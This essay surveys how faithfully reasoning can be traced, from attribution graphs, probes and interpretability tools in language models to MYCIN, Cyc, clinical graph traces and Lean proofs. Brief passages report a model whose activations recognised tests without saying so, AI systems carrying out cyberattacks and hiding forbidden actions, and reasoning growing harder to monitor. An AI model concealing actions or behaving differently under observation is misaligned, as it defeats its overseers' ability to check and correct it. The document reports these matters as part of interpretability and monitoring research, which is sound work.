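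Addition is even less like a single path. For 36 + 59, one group of features in Haiku estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence. It kept the approximate size but ended the number as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same pattern would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

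Almost none of the features represent the whole answer until the last layers. A faithful record of this addition would therefore be a graph of partial calculations that converge on the answer. A child's method of adding the units and carrying the 1 would be a plausible explanation but not a faithful one.

Some shortcuts may develop during training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* by training small transformers from scratch on artificial graphs. They knew every link in each graph, so they could check every step a model wrote. They identified two kinds of error, path reuse and path compression.

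Path reuse occurs when a model follows a remembered route instead of using the information in its prompt. Dai and colleagues generated 225,808 smaller graphs from a random graph of ten nodes by leaving out nodes or links. Each training example listed the links in one smaller graph and gave a path that used only those links. In the paper's illustration, the prompt contains links from John to Kim and from Kim to Scott, but the model goes directly from John to Scott, using a link that is in the full graph but not in the prompt.

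When the researchers trained a model on 20% of the examples, it learned the full graph first and only later began to respect the limits in the prompt. With 0.1% of the examples, it kept ignoring those limits however long training continued. Similarly, language models followed the graph less often when Pham and colleagues replaced the Euro with the French franc. But those models were far larger and had learned from ordinary text, so the cause may be different.

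In path compression, a model that has to remember a route without any help from the prompt skips some of its steps. If the correct path is David, John, Kim, Scott, for example, the model may write David, Kim, Scott after long training. The model tended to jump to nodes a few links further on, and its mistakes often involved nodes with many outgoing links. Dai and colleagues attribute this to routes that appear very often in the training data, and find that some lost steps are hard to restore with later training.

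A compressed path can end in the right place and still be a false record. If each link means "is a parent of", a direct link from David to Kim is false, because David is not Kim's parent. The experiments also suggest that Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be a compressed version of the route through Texas. But Haiku may instead have learned the shortcut directly from texts that mention both cities, and experiments on artificial graphs can't show which explanation is right.

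### Probing for the graph of a proof

Researchers build an attribution graph for one prompt by working backwards from the output. To make a probe, they choose a property they expect to find, such as the position of a step in a proof, and train a simple formula to calculate it from a network's activations.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, used probes to look for the dependency graphs of whole arguments. DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose links have a direction and never form a loop. Suppose premises A and B give the conclusion C, and C and another premise D give the answer E. The probes estimate:

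- depth, which is how far along the argument a statement comes: 0 for A and B, 1 for C and D, and 2 for E
- distance, which is the number of steps between two statements on the same route: 2 for A and E
- adjacency, which is whether a direct link joins two statements: yes for A and C, no for A and E

D has a depth of 1 even though it is a premise, because depth depends on the longest route from a statement to the answer.

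The team gave the language model Qwen3-14B the facts and rules of a logic problem, followed by only one statement from the proof. The probe for each property was a single weighted sum of the model's activations, so it had little capacity to compute the structure on its own.

The probes recovered the structure best at around layer 25, in the middle part of the network. Statements near the start of an argument were clearest in earlier layers, and those near the end in later ones. The researchers also ran three controls. The probes did much worse when the model saw the statement without the problem, and worse still when word counts replaced the activations. Probes trained on shuffled labels recovered almost nothing.

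They also applied the probes while the model wrote out its reasoning. The correct and incorrect attempts started with similar scores. As the text went on, the dependency graph became clearer in the attempts that ended with the right answer, but hardly changed in the others. The probes could therefore help identify reasoning that is going wrong, even if the text reads well.

### Dead salmon and the limits of probes

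A probe can find information that the model never uses. The activations for "Dallas" might contain the fact that the name has six letters, and a probe could learn to read it, but that fact is irrelevant to naming the capital of Texas.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of problem to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some appeared significant by chance.

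Studies of neural networks have had similar results. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes and sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and comparing it with specific alternatives. One such comparison would be to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe works as well there, training did not create the structure it found.

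Interventions partly address the objection because they test whether the structure affects the output. Zhong and colleagues paused Qwen3-4B after it had written 384 tokens and adjusted its activations to move the probes' estimates closer to the correct dependency graph. In another version, they repeated the adjustment after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Some attempts that had originally failed reached the right answer.

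This suggests that the directions found by the probes influence the model's reasoning. But the researchers needed the correct graph to calculate the adjustment, so the adjustment may have given the model information about the solution. The experiment also doesn't show that the model relies on these directions when nobody adjusts them.

The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence because it tests a precise prediction. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento" instead.

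Even so, the intervention forced the features to values they might never reach in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the greatest effect. The experiment's design also guaranteed that some of the effects on other features would match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can give plausible explanations of random networks, so interventions need comparisons with alternatives as much as probes do.

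### New tools in 2026 and the return to neurons

Researchers outside Anthropic can repeat this kind of experiment with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that builds attribution graphs for any model with suitable transcoders. It also lets them set a feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes.

Some newer work tries to explain attention as well. *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a forum post by nuppal (2026), describes replacing both the attention and the MLPs in GPT-2, a small older model. One transcoder represents the kind of information relevant to each token, another represents the kind of information each token contains, and a third handles the information that moves between tokens. The first two use about 10 to 20 active features per token. If the method works on larger models, a graph could show why the model attended to 1945 in the question about World War II.

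Other researchers question whether the replacement features are necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. On this view, a neuron that seems to detect unrelated things usually started by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

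Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the estimate also depends on how many weak activations one ignores and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis.

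Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence from another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Turning off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, most of which would have little to do with the neuron.

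A harder test was to turn a neuron off and replace its activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

If most neurons are this easy to describe, researchers could trace routes through the original network rather than through a copy that may work differently. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but that models store facts in a distributed way, so researchers would still have to combine many neurons to find a single fact. A neuron with a clear role may therefore be only part of a step, much as each unit was in Hinton's family-tree network.

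Another approach is to read out the concepts at one layer without tracing every connection. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect later results, averages these estimates over many positions in a text, and uses the average to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version. They call this result preliminary.

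Natural language autoencoders go further and turn activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description probably contains much of the information in the activations.

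The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth or readability, so a description may contain false statements that happen to help the second model. It also describes what the activations contain at one point, which may not be what led to the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test by researchers, but its output did not mention this.

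The descriptions agree with attribution graphs on at least one kind of behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote the first word of the next line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the new method also shows Claude planning rhymes. Anthropic produced both results, so they are not independent replications, but the methods work very differently.

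### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that a complete account of neural networks was no longer its main goal (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable parts and describing how these parts produce behaviour. It now prioritises work that is likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studying how models think at different levels of detail.

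One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers increasingly need tools that inspect activations directly.

Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what reasoning or circumstances led a model to act as it did. They can often make progress on such questions without explaining the rest of the network.

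The results so far also influenced the decision. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic had already acknowledged that trained researchers need to interpret attribution graphs carefully, which makes the graphs hard to use for checking large numbers of outputs. Text-based tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

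Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe shifting from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving particular safety problems, with experiments to measure progress.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues against making full understanding a lower priority. It claims that many practical methods are certain to stop working eventually, and that a deeper understanding would help people predict which changes could break them. The essay acknowledges that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but points out that researchers can still measure progress towards it and are far from the top of the existing scales.

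## What happened to expert systems, Cyc and clinical graph reasoners in use

Attribution graphs are recent, but programs have kept readable records of their reasoning since the 1970s. Many of these programs were expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have worked out. Their developers soon learned how much a user can get from an accurate list of the rules behind an answer.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

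MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one, then checked whether each rule's conditions held, using further rules or the doctor's answers. As it worked, it built a "history tree". Each node was a goal, stored with the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each one had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed.

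*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN finds the goal above this question in its tree of goals and prints the rule that connects them. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, identifying the organism.

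HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule. When the doctor asks about the staining test, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

The tree also let MYCIN explain what it hadn't done. In an example from Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a doctor asks whether it considered steroids, which weaken the immune system. MYCIN replies that a rule about steroids failed because the patient hadn't received any. It had inferred this from the doctor's earlier answer that the patient was not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. A doctor who had given that answer without thinking of steroids could then find the mistake.

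The history tree was therefore both a justification trace and a search trace. It was faithful because MYCIN built it while running the rules. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, but by 1990 almost all commercial tools for building expert systems offered explanations of this kind.

### The medical reasons missing from the rules

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they left out much of what a student needs. For example, one rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not store that reason, so it could cite the rule but not explain it. A doctor treating a dying child with no other antibiotic available would need the reason to see that the rule should be broken, since stained teeth matter much less than the child's life.

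Some conditions in the rules have little to do with medicine. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition saves a pointless question, since people assume that children aren't alcoholics, but in a trace it looks like a medical premise. According to Clancey, the certainty numbers generally mix how probable a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment, so a reader can't tell what 0.8 measures.

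The rules also left out strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule number 543. The order of the conditions within a rule could reflect a doctor's judgement, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. MYCIN followed that order but had no record of the judgement behind it.

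Adding the missing reasons is difficult. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds, so someone has to decide where to stop. Many steps in the course of an infection can't be observed, and doctors often infer them from the diagnosis instead of using them to reach it. Clancey found that doctors who believed and followed a rule very often couldn't explain why it was correct.

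An explanation can also be memorable and false. Medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited the explanation, although the sign remained useful. A program that printed it would give a plausible but false reason for a rule that works. In his 1993 retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey called such explanations "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but don't prove it correct.

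### Recording why a program was written as it was

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) found the same gap in a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75. Its trace accurately showed this step but not the reason for it. High calcium and digitalis both make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.

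A program can run without containing the medical reasons for its steps, though the programmer needs to know them when writing the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The code does need steps for the computer's bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list, and these filled the trace with details likely to confuse a doctor.

In informal trials in 1979, medical students and qualified doctors used the program and asked questions aloud. One wanted to know why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program couldn't answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

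Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the dosing program. It started from medical facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and general treatment principles, and recorded how it turned them into code. When a doctor questioned a step, XPLAIN could look up the facts and principles behind it. This extends the trace from the running of a program back to its design. The trace still ends at facts and principles that a person entered, so their reliability depends on that person's sources.

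### Building Cyc by hand

MYCIN's rules covered a small part of medicine. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc to give computers the common sense that people use in every subject. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the original plan was to spend ten years encoding 400 encyclopedia articles and all the background knowledge a reader needs to understand them. The work was still going on almost 40 years later.

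According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc's staff decided what to add by examining random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" makes sense only if the reader knows that horses have heads and barns don't. Someone would write this down in logic, generalise it to animals, and add that an animal normally has one head and keeps it for life. Staff checked each statement by hand to make sure it was usually true, as general as possible and in the right context. Because statements are tied to contexts, Cyc can list several Jedi in the context of Star Wars and report that there are none in the real world.

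By 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of handwritten statements and rules, which had taken about 2,000 person-years to produce. Its staff saved a great deal of work by finding good generalisations. For example, it would take on the order of 100 million rules to record separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

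### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus's example of the parent who sees their daughter's first step shows how Cyc uses such rules. To find out whether the parent is smiling, the method is to assume the opposite and look for a contradiction:

1. Assume that the parent isn't smiling.
2. Combine the rules about daughters and children to get "people love their daughters", so this parent loves this daughter.
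3. Use the other rules to establish that her first step makes the parent happy.
4. Conclude that the parent is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

The chain of steps is also the answer to "Why?", and Cyc can translate it into stiff but readable English.

The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true, and some are less reliable than others. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a report on Cyc's commercial launch, mentions the assumption that two people who sit next to each other know each other, but passengers on a train often don't.

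Small doubts accumulate over a long argument. If the steps are independent and each is 95% reliable, a ten-step argument holds only about 60% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, which at the same reliability would hold about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). For a hundred-step argument to hold 95% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable. These figures give the probability that the recorded argument works, but even if it fails, the conclusion may be true for some other reason.

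A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the same premises. With two independent arguments that each hold 60% of the time, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Cyc searches for arguments on both sides and generally selects the more specific ones. Suppose Fred is Spanish and lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc selects the argument that he speaks Basque. A full record of that answer has to include the rejected argument and the rule for choosing between them.

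Researchers can also test a chain of reasoning by checking its intermediate steps. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, but many of the links were unreliable. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain went from a mutation, through a protein and the reactions it affects, to early osteoporosis about ten steps later. This chain also implied that a patient with the mutation would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient database. A neural network that only predicted osteoporosis from the mutation would not have given them this intermediate claim to test.

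### When a module looks up the answer

Cyc stores its knowledge at two levels because general reasoning in an expressive language is slow. At the epistemological level, each statement appears once in one expressive language. At the heuristic level, Cyc stores the same knowledge again in forms that make particular kinds of problem easy, and specialised modules work on those forms. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations and another balances chemical equations. Cyc runs the fastest module that can make progress on a problem, and repeats this until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

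Cyc's last resort was a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem. Lenat writes in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. In practice, Cyc can answer only the questions that its specialised modules can handle, so it may fail to find an answer because no module suits the problem.

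Cyc's modules make it less clear what a complete trace would contain. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, Cyc could follow links from Austin to Texas, the United States and so on up to the galaxy. Instead, one module works out all such connections beforehand and looks up the answer in a single step. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc's trace includes the source of every fact and rule it used, but they don't explain what appears in the trace after such a lookup.

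If the trace contains only the stored result, it accurately shows what the program just did but omits the geography a reader would want to check. Cyc could rebuild the chain of places as a good justification, but the answer would still have come from the stored result. The chain and the stored result could conflict if someone had corrected a link and the module hadn't yet updated its table. The best record would store each result with the links it came from, much as a truth maintenance system does. This could take a lot of space, because a chain of 30 places has 29 links but 435 pairs of places, each of which needs its own result.

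For some modules, the missing steps hardly matter because the answer is easy to check. If a module returns x = 2 as a solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, anyone can substitute 2 for x and get 4 − 10 + 6 = 0.

Cyc's developers also used its traces to shorten its reasoning. When Cyc got the right answers too slowly, they showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The developers often then added a module that took the expert's shortcut. Cyc's engineers therefore know which shortcuts they built, while researchers had to search Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations to find its shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

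### What outsiders could find out about Cyc

The most detailed account of Cyc's abilities comes from its founder, Lenat, who had a large stake in it, and there is little independent evidence. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in 2016 that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that few people outside the company used it. He still wanted a proper evaluation, partly in case researchers were neglecting something valuable. Cyc's customers had paid for it for 30 years, which suggests that they found it useful, but little information was available about what they used it for.

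Davis expected nearly all of Cyc's statements to be true, because people had written them by hand. Measuring how much common sense Cyc lacks is much harder, since nobody has a complete list of it. A test would also have to check whether Cyc can pick the relevant rules out of millions without the others interfering. Davis found the number of published examples "astonishingly small". Most of them combined simple classification with limits on what kind of thing a word can apply to.

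Other outsiders had trouble getting access. Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha, knew Lenat for decades. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, he recalls that Lenat promised him access to Cyc several times but never provided it, and once admitted to being worried that Wolfram would think it was bogus. Tudor and colleagues point out that the extent of Cyc's knowledge is hard to judge because the system is proprietary. They also criticise the computing power needed to run its many reasoners and choose among them, though they were promoting a simpler alternative. In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, Liu concludes that Cyc still shows no evidence of general intelligence and blames the company's secrecy for making matters worse.

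Being able to inspect every step of Cyc's reasoning is of little use to people who can't run the system, and a trace of one answer doesn't show how many other questions the system would fail to answer. The evidence above doesn't show that Cyc's traces were incomplete or its answers wrong.

### Complete traces for 6,720 patients

A clinical study from October 2026 had much more open records. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Surajit Das, 2026) describes a program that explains the output of a medical knowledge graph containing hand-encoded knowledge about dengue, malaria and influenza. For each patient and disease, the program lists the relevant findings and applies rules to them. For example, it recommends a test for an important sign of dengue if nobody has measured that sign and the test is on the approved list.

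Das checked 20,160 traces, three for each of 6,720 patients, and found all of them complete, meaning that each step contains its premises, the rule's identifier, the conclusion, and a reason or source. The program takes the disease scores from the graph reasoner without recalculating them, so its traces explain only what follows from those scores. Das states that the results establish auditability, not clinical correctness or usefulness.

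In a revised version of the study, Das tested a checking program on 90 unaltered traces and 450 altered copies, some of which had a false statement about the patient or a nonexistent source inserted. The program caught all 450 altered copies and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. It could do this because it had the patient's data and a list of valid rules and sources, but it couldn't check whether the medical knowledge in those rules was true.

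Another test in the revised version shows that one wrong premise can change a recommendation. The program normally distinguishes unmeasured findings from those the graph can represent only partly. When Das treated some of the partly represented findings as missing, the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, advice to rest and drink fluids replaced a recommendation for urgent review. A trace with this mistake could still have every required field.

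The accuracy of the underlying reasoner varies widely. Das (2026), in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, tested it on six groups of patients:

| Disease | Patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Dengue | 1,523 | 55.8% |
| Dengue | 989 | 91.4% |
| Dengue | 1,018 | 89.3% |
| Malaria | 2,190 | 70.7% |
| Influenza | 4,569 | 90.6% |

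The dengue and malaria groups total 6,720 patients, the same number as in the first study of the traces. About 77% of these patients were classified correctly, which leaves roughly 1,500 misclassified. The influenza result is also less impressive than it looks, because the data included a molecular test that can confirm the disease.

To get yes-or-no answers, Das used a method that divides all the patients in a group into two clusters according to their evidence. Whether a patient falls into the dengue cluster can therefore depend on who else is in the group, so a trace of that patient's own symptoms and rules can't fully explain the result.

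Traces can still be useful after a mistake. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a study of rare diseases, researchers planted 15 errors in the material that a language model received from a graph. The paper reports that the model resisted 80% of the errors by relying on its parametric knowledge rather than the graph, and repeated two of them (13%). The provenance didn't prevent those two mistakes, but all 15 errors remained traceable to their cited source, so a reader could find out where the mistakes came from.

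*CareGraph* (2026) describes a system for tracking patients' health over time. It measures how reliably the system's records can be traced back to the source data, but not whether the graph improves the final advice. It leaves a comparison of the system's findings with and without the graph for later work.

### Whether language models make graphs cheaper to build

Cyc shows how expensive handwritten knowledge can be. Liu puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million, or nearly $7 per rule. At about 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or about eight minutes per rule, including the time to decide what to write, generalise it and check it.

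Language models can write such statements much faster. Wolfram suspects they could now generate a great many of the statements in Cyc. Lenat and Marcus were more cautious after asking GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this mistake is a poor guide to what current models can do. Lenat and Marcus thought even a garbled draft might save work if Cyc could correct it.

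*DiagTrace* (2026), which covers a related task, describes a dataset of 510 medical cases containing 5,911 events, built with the help of a language model. GPT-4.1 mini audited 100 of the cases and labelled 99.9% of the events faithful to the source and 98.8% of the reasoning supported. A second language model's labels matched 97.6% of those for events and 98.3% of those for reasoning. Two human annotators checked only 20 of the events. GPT-4.1 mini's labels matched one annotator's on 18 of them and the other's on all 20.

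These error rates are low, but they may not apply to a knowledge graph. Extracting events from a medical case is easier than writing a rule that holds for nearly all animals or all patients. Two language models can also make the same mistake, so an answer they agree on may still be wrong.

Even a low error rate matters in a large graph. If 1.2% of 30 million statements were unsupported, that would be 360,000 statements, and about 11% of ten-step chains would contain at least one if errors were independent. Language models made mistakes far more often than this when they converted written reasoning about logic puzzles into graphs.

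The saving therefore depends heavily on how long checking takes. If a person spent one minute on each of 30 million generated statements, checking them would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years. That is an eighth of the effort that went into Cyc, but still a large project. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Oltramari, Paritosh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what a modern successor to Cyc might look like. The paper still describes the lack of verifiable, general-purpose and widely available knowledge as a critical weakness in AI.

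## Machine-checked proofs as complete records of inference

Mathematicians come closer than anyone else to writing down every step of their reasoning, and programs called proof assistants can now store a proof as data and verify each step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math all used the proof assistant Lean for mathematics they released in 2026.

### A two-step proof

*Propositional logic*, a set of course notes from the University of Nottingham, has an example about a trip to the zoo. If the sun shines, we go to the zoo, and if we go to the zoo, we are happy. Suppose the sun is shining. With P for "the sun is shining", Q for "we go to the zoo" and R for "we are happy", the task is to derive R from P, "P implies Q" and "Q implies R". In Lean, the whole argument fits on a few lines:

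```
theorem happy (P Q R : Prop)
  (p : P) (p2q : P → Q) (q2r : Q → R) : R :=
  q2r (p2q p)
```

The first two lines list the premises and the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. Lean treats each statement as a type, the kind of label that programming languages use to tell numbers from text. Anything of type P counts as a proof of P, and a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking types, as Lean's tutorial explains. The expression q2r (p2q p), which logicians call a proof term, works from the inside out:

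1. p is a proof of P.
2. p2q turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, so p2q p is a proof of Q.
3. q2r turns a proof of Q into a proof of R, so q2r (p2q p) is a proof of R.

The term records a route from P through Q to R, much like the path from Paris through France to the Euro. Lean would reject q2r p, which skips the middle step, because q2r needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

Proof terms can also express much more than paths. One built-in function takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns a proof of "P and Q", so a proof can combine several lines of argument to reach one conclusion. Lean also has "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", so it can be used to state that all of George's friends have children, which no path can represent.

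### Why nobody has to trust the author

People usually build long proof terms with commands called tactics, which often work backwards from the goal. In the zoo example, the command "apply q2r" changes the goal from R to Q, "apply p2q" changes it from Q to P, and "exact p" finishes the proof. A small program called the kernel, which according to Lean's reference manual only checks proof terms, then checks the result. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it.

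The manual for Rocq, another proof assistant, calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion. The part that people have to trust stays small, however complicated the rest of the system becomes. A neural network with billions of weights that nobody understands can write the tactics. Whether it finds a proof by following a hint, guessing or copying a textbook doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

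Machine-checked proofs are the strongest case for full traceability. Mathematicians accept a theorem because of its proof term, which they have in full, so they don't need to know what led a model to the theorem. A regulator investigating a refused loan does need to know what actually caused the model's decision.

The kernel is still software, and there are ways to get around its checks or mislead its users. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will treat the unproved statement as an axiom, which it assumes without proof. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems. A finished proof normally needs no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

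Lean's guide to validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that contains the theorem's statement but no proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions, adds no forbidden axioms, and is accepted by the chosen kernels. Different people wrote some of these kernels independently, so they are less likely to share a mistake. The precaution is reasonable because Lean (2026) fixed a bug in July that could have let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved. Lean's September release (2026) fixed three more problems in the kernel that AI-driven testing had found.

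### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how hard the first proof was to check. Andrew Wiles presented it in 1993, and two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took another year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. The 1995 version was 129 pages long and relied on a large body of earlier work.

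In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, of which roughly 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. The people involved commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents built on existing human work, including Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

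The classification of finite simple groups is larger still. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, which earned it the nickname "the enormous theorem". Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version. It has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A few days later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version, about 16 million lines long, of a 7,500-page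 reference work on algebraic geometry.

Writing out every step exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy places that needed more than minor corrections. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the Lean proof uses a different argument. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 also suggests why checking matters. Three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

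In principle, anyone can replay these proofs, but doing so takes a powerful computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading his own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, tried to compile Anthropic's version, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that even on this machine the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The proof compiled successfully and passed the comparator check.

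Reading the proofs is much less practical than replaying them. Reading the classification at one line per second, without a break, would take about 500 days.

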